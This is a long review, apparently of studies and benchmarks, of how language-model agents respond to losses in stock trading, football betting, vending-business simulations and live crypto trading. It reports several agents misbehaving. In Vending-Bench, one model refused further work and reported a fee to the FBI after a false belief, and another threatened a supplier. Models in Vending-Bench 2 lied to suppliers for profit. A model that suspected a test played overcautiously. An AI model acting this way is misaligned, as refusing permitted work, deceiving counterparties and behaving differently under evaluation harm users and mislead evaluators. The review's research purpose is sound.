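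Intended exposure fell between the first and last quarters of the year in all 15 runs. The average fall was 0.48 with true reports, 0.55 with placebo reports and 0.44 with hidden reports. The models became more cautious by about the same amount whether or not they received accurate reports. They could see their accounts and recent prices in every condition, so they may have been reacting to their losses or to market movements. Either would count as adapting, but only a reaction to losses would be risk-reactive behaviour.

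This also weakens one of Xue's main arguments. With true reports, all five models' calibration scores improved during the year, which Xue takes as evidence that they learned from the feedback. But a model that becomes more cautious for any reason will propose fewer trades that exceed the limits. The number of weeks is also small. For every model, the risk layer intervened in all 13 weeks of the first quarter and in 9 or 10 of the 13 weeks of the last quarter.

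The evidence that true reports mattered is strongest for Gemini. Its gap in the last quarter was less than half as large with true reports as with hidden ones. The same difference appeared in two shorter tests with 51 stocks, which replayed the falls in technology shares in 2022 and in bank shares in 2023 without giving the model the dates. Gemini's calibration score was 0.44 with true reports and 0.14 with hidden ones in the first test, and 0.40 and 0.18 in the second. For GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the two scores were within 0.03 of each other in both tests. Gemini stayed closer to the limits with true reports, but its return was slightly lower in both tests. Each test lasted only 12 decisions, but Gemini's response is less likely to be due to chance because it appeared in both.

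Some models repeated proposals that the risk layer had already cut. In an hourly test with 51 stocks, GPT-5.5 proposed putting a combined 160% of the account into the two classes of Alphabet shares, which move almost identically. The risk layer cut this to 9.5%. About thirty decisions later, GPT-5.5 proposed 160% again, and the layer cut it to 8%. The model may have misunderstood the task and used the percentages to rate each share rather than to divide up the account. Stating the cap and defining the numbers in the prompt would be an easy way to check this.

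A model that responds to reports may also respond to false ones. Xue gave three models a severe but invented report of repeated cuts, violations and rejected orders. Their intended exposure in the last quarter was lower than with true reports, by 0.04 for GPT-5.5, 0.10 for Claude and 0.14 for Gemini. GPT-5.5's difference is too small to mean much, because its two runs with true reports also differed by 0.04. The other two differences are larger, but repeated runs are needed before concluding that a false report can make these models halt or cut their risk.

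The risk layer, which can cap position sizes, did not reliably reduce losses either. Xue ran two unnamed models with and without it. With the layer, one lost 30.6% instead of 16.6% and the other lost 10.3% instead of 8.9%, although their maximum drawdowns were 2 and 4 percentage points smaller.

### Plans before the largest drawdown

Xue also looked for signs of trouble in the models' written plans. Xue converted each week's plan into a list of numbers, or vector, so that plans with similar wording have similar vectors. Xue then averaged the vectors for ordinary weeks, for the four weeks before the lowest point of the largest drawdown, and for the weeks from that point onward. A distance of zero between two averages means they point in the same direction.

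In the two unnamed models with a risk layer, the plans from the four weeks before the low point were about 0.12 away from the ordinary plans, and the later plans were 0.05 and 0.06 away. Without a risk layer, the distance also fell in one model, from 0.18 to 0.12, but not in the other, where it went from 0.09 to 0.10.

Xue describes the shift as an early sign of failure, but the timing makes it a doubtful warning. A drawdown starts at the peak, so the four weeks before its lowest point are usually part of the drawdown. The model's plans may have changed because it was already losing money. An average of only four plans is also noisy, and the noise increases its distance from the ordinary average even if nothing has changed.

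A broader test used 80 low points from eight runs. The plans became less varied just before 85% or 97.5% of them, depending on how Xue converted the text into numbers. But each 52-week run averaged ten low points, so the four-week warning periods before them add up to 40 weeks per run, although some may overlap. A useful warning sign would need to appear before the losses began and be absent in most other weeks.

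The effect was less consistent when Xue asked three models for portfolio weights without written reasons. Before low points, GPT-5.5's weights became less varied, Claude's became slightly less varied, and Gemini's became slightly more varied. A model's written plans may therefore change before its trades do, or without a matching change in its trades. For now, the account balance is a simpler and more reliable sign that an agent is in a drawdown.

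### Remembered prices and assigned strategies

Recorded prices are also a problem because the model's training data may cover the same period. If an agent buys more shares as they fall in a replay of the March 2020 crash, it may be chasing its losses or buying because the shares seem cheap. It may also be using information from training that the market recovered within months. The same information could make an agent that holds through the crash look patient. Neither result would show how the agent would handle a new crash.

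Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite came out in 2025, so its training text may include the 2024 prices it traded in the study by Li, Wan and colleagues. Remembered prices are less likely to be a problem in TradeArena's yearly test, where every model lost money, and they can't affect Ouyang and Sui's auction market, where the agents set the prices themselves.

One remedy is to hide the identity of the stocks. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* removes ticker symbols and company names to check whether a model's signals survive without them, and Zhang and colleagues also anonymised their price histories. A model might still recognise a famous crash from the shape of its price curve, so testing on a period after the model's training data ends is safer. That period also needs to be long enough, because short periods and small selections of stocks make trading agents look better than they are, as Li, Kim and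 colleagues (2025) warn in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*

In a simulation, unlike with a live account, a researcher could copy an agent's account halfway through a run and change only the recorded purchase prices, so that the same shares show a gain in one copy and a loss in the other. The cash, holdings, market history and forecasts would be identical, so if the agent sold more often in the copy with a gain, the purchase price would have to be the reason. Repeating this many times would measure the disposition effect much more directly than comparing agents that happen to have gains or losses.

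Such a test would need a prompt that doesn't already determine the result. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated stock market in which agents with different instructions competed, and found that they followed their assigned strategies even when this lost them money. An agent told to buy whenever a share looks cheap may keep buying as the price falls. It would be following a strategy that the prompt's writer chose without including a condition for abandoning it, even though it would look like a trader trying to win back its losses.

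## Long simulations: a betting season and a vending business

The agents in Lopez-Lira's market followed the strategies in their prompts. An agent that bets through a whole season or runs a business for a year has to devise its own strategy, and a long run also tests whether it follows that strategy. After a loss, the agent may not know the right response, may know it but fail to carry it out, or may carry it out based on wrong facts.

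### Three failures that produce the same loss

Suppose three agents each have £200 left after a run of losses. The next bet pays even money and has a 50% chance of winning, so the Kelly stake is zero. Each agent stakes £20 and loses, for a different reason:

- Agent A doesn't know the rule. It stakes £20 because that seems moderate.
- Agent B correctly works out a stake of zero, but its betting program has a default stake of £20 that it never changes.
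- Agent C cautiously stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount. It wrongly believes that it has a 70% chance of winning, which makes its stake 10% of the account, or £20.

Their profit curves are identical. To tell them apart, a researcher could question each agent just before it bets.

| Failure | What the answers would show | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing the rule | The agent gives a wrong stake even when told the correct odds | Explaining the rule |
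| Not applying the rule | The agent gives the right stake and then bets a different amount | Having the harness calculate and place the stake |
| Applying it to a false picture | The stake follows from the agent's figures, but the figures are wrong | Supplying the facts or making the agent check them |

Understanding the task better would help agent A but not agent B. It would help agent C only if the false belief was about the rules of the task.

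*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's results are a poor guide to what it knows. Agents attempted tasks in text adventure games, then answered questions about the rooms, objects and locks they had come across. GPT-5.1 completed 69% of the tasks and answered 50% of the questions correctly. The much smaller Qwen3-32B, with its full history in view, completed 34% of the tasks but answered 59% of the questions correctly. In a betting experiment, it would be best to question a copy of the agent, because the questions might change how the original bets.

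### A season of football betting

*KellyBench*, a test that the company General Reasoning published in April 2026, gives each agent £220 to bet with over the 120 matchdays of the 2023–24 English Premier League season. On each matchday, the agent sees the fixtures and the bookmakers' odds. It can bet on a home win, a draw or an away win, or on whether a match will have more than 2.5 goals. After the matches, it receives the results and detailed player statistics.

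The agent also has match results going back to 1993 and a computer without internet access, where it can write its own forecasting programs. A run takes 500 to 1,000 tool calls and costs about $2,000 with a model like GPT-5.4.

The odds include a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%, so an agent whose probabilities are no better than the bookmaker's loses about 5% of everything it stakes. Its money will grow only if its probabilities are better by enough to cover that margin. Otherwise, the Kelly stake is zero. The rules require at least one bet per matchday, but the bet can be as small as a penny, so an agent can almost stop betting.

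The score for each matchday is the change in the logarithm of the agent's money, the log-wealth reward described earlier, so the scoring isn't short-sighted. But the experiment didn't train the models on this score, so it can't test whether reward design explains their behavior.

Five models each played the season five times. The last column is a grade for the quality of their strategies.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Bankrupt runs | Strategy grade |
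|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 | 26.5% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 | 8.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 | 12.7% |

Only three of the 25 runs made money. On the bets they placed, all five models' probabilities were less accurate on average than the bookmakers'. A person with two years' experience of football forecasting had a week to build a strategy and made 5.1% on 39 bets. The strategy's own probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money, so this profit doesn't prove that the season was beatable.

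*KellyBench* doesn't report maximum drawdowns, but its descriptions of individual runs give enough highs and lows to calculate a minimum for some of them.

| Run | High | Later low | Maximum drawdown, at least | Final return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, best run | £496 | £295 | 41% | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, near break-even | £220 | £135 | 39% | −0.3% |
| GLM-5, best run | £220 | £93 | 58% | −14% |
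| GLM-5, another run | £464 | £155 | 67% | −30% |
| Kimi K2.5, one run | £374 | £25 | 93% | −89% |

The most profitable run was probably much more volatile than the table shows. GPT-5.4 was staking 8% of its money per bet when it lost ten bets in a row in March and April. It then won a bet of £8.64 at odds of 10. That stake implies an account of about £108, which would be 78% below the peak if the account had already peaked. Few owners would tolerate such a fall, and without that win the run might well have ended in a loss.

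General Reasoning ran three other models in an earlier version, but two of them, Grok 4.20 and Arcee Trinity, struggled to use the tools at all. Results for the leading models of late 2026 don't seem to be available.

### What the agents planned and what they bet

Nearly every model discussed Kelly staking in its reasoning. Yet in 9 of the 25 runs the agent used neither the Kelly rule nor any other principled way of sizing its bets, and in 7 runs it wrote code for the Kelly rule and never used it. (A run can count in both groups.)

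Departing from the Kelly rule wasn't always harmful. GPT-5.4 discussed the rule at length but usually staked a fixed 4% to 8% of its money, and it had the best average return. In one of its bankrupt runs, Gemini staked a flat £10 each time and didn't use its Kelly code.

In the most extreme run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function that calculates a quarter of the Kelly stake from the chance of winning, the odds and the current bankroll, and returns zero if the bet is unfavourable. With about £256 in the account and a 60% chance of winning an even-money bet, the full Kelly stake is 20% of the account, so the function would return 5%, or about £12.80. Even for a certain win, it would return only a quarter of the account, or about £64.

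Kimi went bankrupt without ever managing to run its prediction program. It sent about fifty broken commands in a row, and then one malformed call bet £251, about 98% of its money, on Burnley against Luton.

Kimi didn't intend this bet and was slightly ahead for the season when it placed it, although on a profit curve it looks like a gambler risking everything to recover a loss. Kimi knew the staking rule but failed to apply it, so explaining the rule again would not have helped. A risk layer with a limit of, say, 10% per bet would have stopped the bet.

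Another Kimi run also staked everything on one match, but did so deliberately. It calculated a Kelly stake for its final bet, then overrode it. This could be loss chasing, but the outcome alone isn't enough to tell why Kimi did it. The first run also knew the Kelly rule, but its all-in bet could be blamed on its tools.

GLM-5 often identified problems without fixing them. In its best run, it critiqued its forecasts three times and correctly traced their errors to a fixed 25% chance of a draw and too much faith in home teams. It bet more selectively, which helped it recover from £93, but it corrected neither problem.

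Some of this gap between diagnosis and action may come from the instructions. The models' training data probably includes the season's results, so the prompt told agents to follow a rules-based strategy and not their intuition. It threatened to ban them and take their money if they disobeyed. GPT-5.4 noted in one run that it knew Manchester City had beaten Burnley 3–0, but still used its forecasting program, as instructed. Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly noticed that its program was overrating newly promoted teams such as Burnley, but bet on them because it was supposed to follow the program. *KellyBench* counts this as a failure to act on a diagnosis, but the agent may also have been obeying a prompt that made overruling the program seem dangerous. Testing agents with a prompt that explicitly allowed them to correct faulty forecasts would help distinguish these explanations.

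### The right rule with the wrong odds

On its first matchday, Opus applied the quarter-Kelly rule to a wrong probability. Its program gave Burnley a 40.1% chance of beating Manchester City, the reigning champions, at odds that implied 12.5%. Opus staked £17, about 8% of its £220, which is a quarter of the Kelly stake for a 40.1% chance. The Kelly stake would have been zero if the 12.5% implied by the odds was right. Opus lost this bet and two smaller ones on the same match, for a total loss of £28, or 13% of its money.

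The loss was weak evidence against the program, since a team with a 40% chance of winning loses or draws most of the time. The gap between 40.1% and 12.5%, which was visible before the bet, was a much stronger warning. Opus then examined the program, found that it relied too heavily on how often home teams win, and rebuilt it to give weight to the bookmakers' odds. The account fell to £135 and recovered to £219.

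One GPT-5.4 run adapted more simply. After finding that its forecasts were slightly less accurate than the bookmakers', it bet a penny on 60% of matchdays. This ruled out a large profit, but it was the right choice for an agent with no edge.

### Whether agents revised their forecasts

*KellyBench* says that most runs fitted their forecasting models once and never updated them, but it also reports that 7 of 25 runs never retrained. The "most" may include runs that made only minor updates. Runs that adapted fully lost 11.1% on average, those that adapted partly lost 49.6%, and those that never adapted lost 70.0%.

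This doesn't prove that adapting caused the better results, because the stronger models also adapted more. Comparing runs by the same model is fairer, but those comparisons give mixed evidence. The only Gemini run that retrained made 33.7%, while the other four lost 91% on average. But Opus's best run made no changes during the season and succeeded with small stakes. GPT-5.4's worst run was in one respect its most adaptive. It tracked four betting rules and kept switching to the one with the best returns so far, which can simply mean reacting to luck.

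Agents made changes in response to a losing streak less often than they did routine retraining. In one run, Opus cut its stakes from 25% to 15% of the Kelly amount after a series of drawdowns. This was reasonable because Opus had only estimated its edge, and the losses were some evidence that the estimate was too high.

The strategy grade comes from a 52-point rubric that General Reasoning drew up with experts from betting funds. It covers 45 criteria, such as whether the agent tracks changes in team strength, treats promoted teams differently, allows for lucky results when testing many ideas, and stakes a fraction of the Kelly amount. The grade measures the whole strategy, not how well the agent responds to a particular loss. About 8% of runs that scored 11 to 18 points went bankrupt, compared with about 55% of runs that scored 5 or fewer. Part of that difference arises because careful staking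 both earns points and reduces the risk of bankruptcy.

Giving Opus the rubric before it started raised its grade to 55%, and it lost only 0.7% on average over three runs. This suggests that it had done poorly before partly because it didn't know what a good strategy involved. It still didn't follow all of the rubric, so lack of knowledge wasn't the only problem. The improvement in returns could also be luck, since each test had three runs and Opus's best and worst ordinary runs were 66 percentage points apart. Giving it more than thirty research papers didn't improve its grade or its returns, but it didn't read all of them thoroughly.

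In 8 of the 25 runs, the agent declared the season finished before it ended. One Kimi run wrote six final summaries as its bankroll fell from 68% to 16% of the starting amount, and for about eighteen matchdays it acted as if it had nothing left to do. The pause may have helped, since its bets were losing money, but it resulted from a mistake about whether the season had ended rather than a sensible decision to stop.

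### A vending business that closed over a late delivery

The same kind of mistake had more dramatic results in an older simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which models run a vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a daily fee of $2. The agent finds suppliers, orders by email, sets prices, and tells a second agent to stock the machine. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

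Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the models at the time, finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory over five runs. One person who tried the task finished with $844. But in its worst run, Sonnet made no sales and finished with $476.

That run went wrong in a series of steps:

1. Sonnet ordered goods and received an expected delivery date.
2. On the morning of that date, it assumed the goods had arrived and tried to stock the machine. Deliveries could come later in the day, so the attempt failed.
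3. It took the failure for a fault in the system. It also misremembered the rules and thought the business would fail after ten days without sales.
4. It looked for a support team that didn't exist, and then announced that it had closed the business.
5. The $2 fee continued. Sonnet reported it to the FBI as theft and refused to do any more work.

Sonnet reported that it had lost $24 and still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days. It had never sold anything, so it hadn't learned that the business was unprofitable. It stopped in response to events that hadn't happened. If the business really had closed, complaining about further charges would have been reasonable, though the FBI was an unusual place to complain.

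Sonnet needed to check its stock again later that day. More caution or a better rule for when to stop would not have helped here. Recovery could be simple. One Gemini 2.0 Flash run had given up, but eventually noticed that the delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to stock the machine. It tried again and made some sales.

Other models responded differently to false beliefs about deliveries. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods arrived, and spent the rest of the run threatening the supplier with legal action. The worst o3-mini run began with the same mistake and later stopped calling its tools correctly for about 1,300 messages. All of these would appear as a flat or slowly falling line on a profit curve.

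Backlund and Petersson doubted that limited memory was the main cause. Sonnet stopped making sales an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, and across the models there was little relation between when memory filled up and when sales stopped. In their tests, GPT-4o mini did worse with more memory.

### How newer models run the business

Current models keep the business going much better. In *Vending-Bench 2*, the successor from Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, each run covers a full year and the score is the final bank balance. The company clarified the scoring and improved the tools for notes and reminders. It also made the business harder to run, because suppliers may cheat the agent, deliver late or close down, and customers may demand refunds.

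Agents again start with $500. GPT-6 Astra finishes with an average of $15,515. The best models use their tools at a steady rate all year. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. These figures can't be compared directly with the 2025 results because the rules and run length changed. They also don't measure how well the models handled setbacks, and some of the profit came from lying to suppliers.

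Models can still act on wrong assumptions about the business. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs on how GPT-5.1, a model from 2025, paid a supplier that turned out to have closed.

Claude Fable 5.2 had nearly the opposite problem in November 2026. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a post by Andon Labs, Fable realised that it was in a test and remembered details from the original paper. It suspected that a supplier's closure was a trap and that customers' complaints were part of the test. It placed only orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and finished twelfth with $9,628. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, had $16,484.

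Fable was right that it was being tested, and the benchmark includes suppliers that close. But an agent whose supplier closes needs a new one, whether or not someone planned the closure. Andon Labs attributes Fable's low score partly to excessive caution and partly to poor bargaining and trouble remembering things.

Agents made smaller mistakes of the same kind in a harder simulation. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) had five recent models each run twenty vending machines from one warehouse for 180 days. All 15 runs ended with more money than they started with, but only GPT-6.1 Sol did better than a fixed restocking rule. The other four models finished with between 43% and 70% of the net assets the rule produced.

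In one run, Kimi K3 found that the warehouse held 4,701 items in total and ordered staff to restock seven machines. The simulator rejected all 49 requests because the warehouse didn't have enough of the products requested. Kimi could restock a machine but had treated the total stock as the stock of each product.

GLM-5.3-Flash made a similar mistake, corrected it, and then repeated it. On day 163, it requested four units of a product for each of four machines when the warehouse had only three units left. After the requests were rejected, it sent the three units to one machine. Five days later, it made the same four impossible requests and fixed them the same way. The agents kept a notebook throughout the run, so GLM could have written itself a reminder to check each product's stock first. Shi and colleagues present these cases as illustrations and don't estimate how common they are.

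## Live trading with real money and enforced loss limits

Researchers can't rerun a live market under the same conditions, as they can with a simulated shop. But live trading prevents a model from relying on prices it remembers from training, and real orders incur fees and interact with other traders' orders. The largest published records come from companies that build trading agents. Much of the trading in these records used paper accounts, which follow live prices without real money.

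### Two fleets of user-owned agents

Barton and colleagues followed two fleets of agents on platforms run by their own company, DX Research Group, which charges a fee on trades in the second fleet. Their main conclusion, that the software around a model affects trading more than the model does, also suits the company because it builds such software. Still, they report that most accounts in the first fleet lost money, that the second fleet lost money overall, and that they retracted three of their earlier findings.

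In the first fleet, 3,505 users each funded an account with the cryptocurrency ether. The agents traded twelve memecoins, cryptocurrencies that usually start as jokes, for 21 days in February and March 2026. The same model, Qwen3-235B, ran every account and chose about every five minutes whether to buy, sell or do nothing. Owners wrote a strategy and set five sliders, such as trade size and trading activity, but couldn't pick the trades. Each trade cost 2.3% in fees, so buying and selling a coin cost about 4.5%. Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit, and the median account ended with about half its money.

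The second fleet traded perpetual futures from June to August 2026. These contracts follow an asset's price, never expire, and let a trader hold a position several times larger than the deposit behind it. This multiple is called leverage. At a leverage of 5, a 4% fall in price costs a buyer 20% of the deposit, and a 20% fall would use up all of it. The exchange liquidates (closes) the position shortly before that point.

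Around a hundred of these agents were active at a time, mostly with paper accounts that started at $10,000. The simulation filled orders at exactly the market price, left out the regular payments that holders of these contracts make to each other, and liquidated positions later than the real exchange would have, so real accounts would probably have done worse.

Over four days in August, the agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of traders on the same exchange. Over a week, 15% of the agents were in profit, compared with 53% of the traders. The sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, so it may over-represent better traders.

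An agent's win rate doesn't show whether it will run out of money. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* describes a hobbyist's agent that won about 60% of its bets on the price of Bitcoin and still lost all its money. This can easily happen when the wins are smaller than the losses. For example, an agent that pays 70 cents for each bet and gets a dollar back when it wins has to win more than 70% of its bets to make a profit.

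### Gains that turned into losses

Barton and colleagues examined 6,400 closed positions from the second fleet. In 43.2% of them, the price moved at least 3% in the agent's favour within a day of the trade. Agents closed 49.3% of those positions at a loss, or about 1,360 positions, one in five of the total. Only 13.3% of the positions that had been at least 3% ahead kept half or more of their best gain.

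Timing may explain part of this apparent failure to take profits. The median trade in the August sample lasted about two hours. If the one-day window continues after an agent closes its position, some of the favourable moves came too late for the agent to benefit. Prices also move a lot in these markets, so many positions will be 3% ahead at some point even if the agent has no skill. An agent can't know at the time that a gain of 3% is the largest it will get.

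Barton and colleagues ran a fairer test by calculating what would have happened if the same positions had all closed automatically at a 2% loss or a 4% gain, whichever came first. Under this rule, an agent breaks even before fees if it wins one trade in three.

The rule would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points per position. About 60% of that improvement came from the 205 positions that had ended in liquidation. These were only 3.2% of all positions but accounted for 74% of the money lost on losing trades. None of the sixteen exit rules that Barton and colleagues tried made the fleet profitable, which is unsurprising if the agents couldn't predict prices.

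### User settings and recent losses

Each one-step increase in the risk slider raised an agent's leverage by 0.425 on average, so moving from the lowest setting to the highest added about 1.7. Stable differences between agents accounted for 60% of the variation in leverage. When users specified a leverage level in their written strategy, the agents followed it closely.

The agents did not adjust their leverage to market volatility. When Barton and colleagues sorted the positions into six groups by how much prices had been moving, the median leverage was 5 in every group. The liquidation rate was 0.7% in the least volatile group and 4.3% in the most volatile. Agents that users had set to follow price trends and had given the highest trading-frequency setting held about 11% of the positions but accounted for 62% of the liquidations.

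This is strong evidence that settings matter, but it doesn't show that the choice of model is unimportant. Every agent in the first fleet used the same model, and 86 of the 91 agents active in the second fleet on one day in July shared a model. When nearly every agent uses the same model, the model can't explain much of the difference between them.

Barton and colleagues also gave three models 416 recorded situations from live trading and found no significant difference in the quality of their decisions. This is better evidence about whether the choice of model matters, but each situation involved a single decision rather than a series of losses.

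The record contains little direct evidence of what agents did after losing. Barton and colleagues report only that recent profits and losses affected position size much less than user settings did. The effect could still matter after ten losses in a row, and if some agents raised their leverage while others cut it, an average could hide both responses.

If leverage really did stay the same after losses, the agents were persisting, but that wasn't necessarily good discipline. Barton and colleagues found no sign that either fleet could predict prices, and under the Kelly criterion a trader without an edge should not bet at all, before or after a loss.

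Some agents also kept following plans their owners had dropped. One opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its user had deleted, and still cited it three weeks later. The cause was an outdated memory, although someone judging by the agent's profit record would suspect stubbornness after losses.

Some versions of the prompt required agents to work out how far the price could move before liquidation, but this did not make them more careful. Agents stated this distance for 45% of their new positions, and those positions were the same size as the others. Liquidation ended 5.8% of the positions with a stated distance and 1.2% of those without one. Barton and colleagues think agents tended to state the distance when they were already trading aggressively. These agents could calculate a risk without acting on it, like the betting agents that wrote correct Kelly code and never used it.

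### What the first fleet's prompt told the agents

The companion paper, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), describes the first fleet's controls in more detail. It lists firm limits on the size of a trade and on how far its price could slip from the quoted one, and the software rejected trades that broke them. The paper lists no limit on how much an account could lose. An owner could pause the agent or sell everything, but the harness would not do either automatically after a drawdown.

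The sliders changed only the prompt, but they had large effects. Agents traded on 2.8% of their turns at the lowest activity setting and 16.8% at the highest. The trade-size slider raised the typical purchase from about 2% of the available money to about 95%. An owner who chose the top trade-size setting could therefore lose a lot on one coin even if the agent didn't behave differently after a loss.

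The prompt also told the model to "Evaluate each tick independently", where a tick is a five-minute turn. This could encourage myopic evaluation, although the prompt showed the agent its recent actions, average purchase prices and current gains and losses. The instruction may also have been useful, because some agents in earlier tests had treated the number of turns since their last trade as a reason to trade again. Nobody compared otherwise identical agents with and without the instruction, so its effect on losses is unknown.

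One test before the launch gave unusually clear evidence that the agents understood the task poorly. The game regularly eliminated the coin with the lowest market value and gave its holders a share of the leading coin as compensation. When a coin called DOGPANTS crashed during its elimination, the agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours. They treated the crash as proof that their investment had failed, even though they could have ended up with more by holding the coin.

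The developers then rewrote the prompt to explain the payout before showing the crash, without telling the agents to hold. The share of money the affected agents kept invested rose from 42.9% to 78.0%. Barton and colleagues don't report how many agents sold in a later elimination, so the evidence is indirect. But such a large change after an explanation suggests that many agents had misunderstood the rules rather than panicked.

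The same paper found that users who gave specific instructions, such as when to sell, made a profit 4.2 times as often as users who just asked their agents to outperform, though the first group may also have been better traders. An owner also can't assume that a setting will hold. In the first fleet, the activity slider still limited agents whose written strategies called for more trading, but in the second, written strategies often overrode the slider.

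### Stops and the unit R

A stop is a preset price at which a losing trade is closed. If an agent buys at 100 and sets a stop at 98, the harness sells when the price falls to 98. The agent has accepted a loss of 2% in advance. Traders call that accepted loss 1 R, so

loss in R = actual loss ÷ loss at the stop

If the price jumps from 99 to 97 before the harness can sell, the loss is 3%, or 1.5 R.

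In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) used stops to test whether four agents followed their own rules. The agents closed 2,627 positions between February and August 2026, mostly in large cryptocurrencies. About 82% of the positions were simulated at live prices, and the rest were real orders. Naja and colleagues work for Hygentra, which built the agents and sells agent trading, so they have an interest in showing that the agents are disciplined. They published the trade data, so others can repeat most of their checks.

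The main measure is the share of all losses that fell within the stops. Suppose two trades each have a 2% stop, and one loses 2% while the other loses 3%. They lose 5 points in total, 1 of them beyond a stop, so the share is 80%. For the four agents together, 38.7 of the 1,570.5 points lost were beyond the stops, so the share was 97.5%. Only 1.5% of losing trades lost more than 1.5 R.

The loss limits controlled individual losses well, but they didn't make every agent profitable. The agent with the most trades lost 0.043% per trade on average. It would still have lost 0.023% per trade if every loss had ended exactly at its stop. It won 42.5% of its trades and needed to win 44.6% to break even.

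Stop-losses on individual trades don't limit the drawdown of the whole account. An agent that risks 1% of its current balance on each trade and hits thirty stops in a row has a 26% drawdown, even though each stop limited its loss to 1%.

### Three tests for escalation after losses

Naja and colleagues checked in three ways whether the agents took more risk after losses. They compared the agents' stops after a win, after one loss and after two losses. They compared the share of trades that followed a loss with the share that lost money. They also counted how many positions each agent held at once, out of a maximum of five.

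| Agent | Median stop after a win | After one loss | After two losses | Trades that followed a loss | Trades that lost | Runs within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, momentum | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 57.4% | 57.5% | 7 of 7 |
| Agent 2, reversal | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 44.9% | 44.9% | 6 of 7 |
| Agent 3, breakout | 1.25% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 57.0% | 57.3% | 3 of 3 |
| Agent 4, trend | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 49.2% | 49.2% | 7 of 7 |

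After a loss, no agent set wider stops or appeared to trade more often, and Agent 3 set slightly tighter stops. In 23 of 24 runs, the agent stayed within the limit of five positions. In the other run, Agent 2 reached seven positions and stayed above the limit for 28 days.

The stop test is useful because human traders often move a stop further away to avoid accepting a loss. But the test doesn't measure how much money the agent risks. If an agent buys $1,000 of Bitcoin with a 2% stop, it risks $20. If it loses and then buys $5,000 with the same 2% stop, it risks $100. The test would detect no escalation, even though the agent risked five times as much.

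Position sizes are missing for about 89% of the trades, so Naja and colleagues couldn't calculate a drawdown for any account or test whether the agents raised their stakes after losses, the most direct form of loss chasing. The slot-machine researchers could test for this only because they recorded every stake. It is also unclear whether the trading agents could raise their stakes at all, because Naja and colleagues list the model's outputs in one place as the asset, direction, stop and target, but elsewhere include position size.

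The frequency test is much weaker than it looks because it can pass an agent that rushes to trade after losses. Such an agent might hold one position at a time, wait a day after each win, and trade again one minute after each loss. Every trade except the last is still followed by exactly one other trade, so the share of trades that follow a loss would almost exactly equal the share that lose, and the agent would pass.

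The Hygentra agents could hold several positions at once, so the two shares didn't have to match. An agent that opened three positions after each loss, before any other position closed, might have failed the test. A better test would compare the time until the next trade after a win with the time after a loss. The published data include the opening and closing times needed.

Counting open positions shows whether an agent obeyed a limit, but not whether it took more risk because of a loss. An agent could go from one position to five after losing and still be within the limit. Agent 2 broke the limit, but there is no evidence that losses were the reason, and it went on to be the most profitable of the four agents.

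None of the three tests checks whether the agents stopped trading after losses. Agent 2 closed no trades in April, and Agent 3 closed only nine in eleven weeks. Comparing such gaps with the preceding results would help show whether the agents stopped because of losses or found no suitable trades.

### Which part of the system limited the losses

The model proposed each trade and its stop, and separate software, which Hygentra calls the engine, opened and closed the positions. When the price reached a stop, the engine closed the trade without input from the model. The 97.5% figure therefore mostly measures how well the engine worked, and it would have been the same for a model strongly inclined to hold losing trades.

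The engine's stops and profit targets were off from 13 to 25 August because of a deliberate configuration change during the company's infrastructure move. Other software or outside events closed 30 positions during that time. When the engine came back, it recorded overdue stops at their preset prices, so some of the recorded losses may be smaller than those a real account would have taken. The agents had no part in the change, but it removed their main protection during a sharp rise in prices, when most of them tended to bet on falls.

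The model was more responsible for the stable stops, because it set a new one for each trade. It could also look up its past trades and their results, and the prompt told it to use them. So it probably had information about many of its losses and still didn't widen its stops. However, the prompt also set out each agent's risk rules, and each agent's median stop was the same in six of the seven months. The simplest explanation is that the model kept following those rules. That is valuable in a trading agent, but it doesn't show how much risk the model would take after a loss without them.

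Hygentra could separate the effect of the model's own judgement from that of the prompt's rules by running pairs of simulated agents at the same live prices. Both would receive the same strategy, but only one would receive rules about stops. If both agents kept their stops and stakes steady after losses, much of that steadiness would come from the model's judgement, but if only the agent with rules did, much of it would come from the rules. The engine could still enforce an emergency limit on both.

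An enforced stop acts on a position that is already losing money, whereas TradeArena's risk layer shrank proposed trades before they happened. Neither prevents the agent from proposing another bad trade a few minutes later.

### Academic designs without enforced limits

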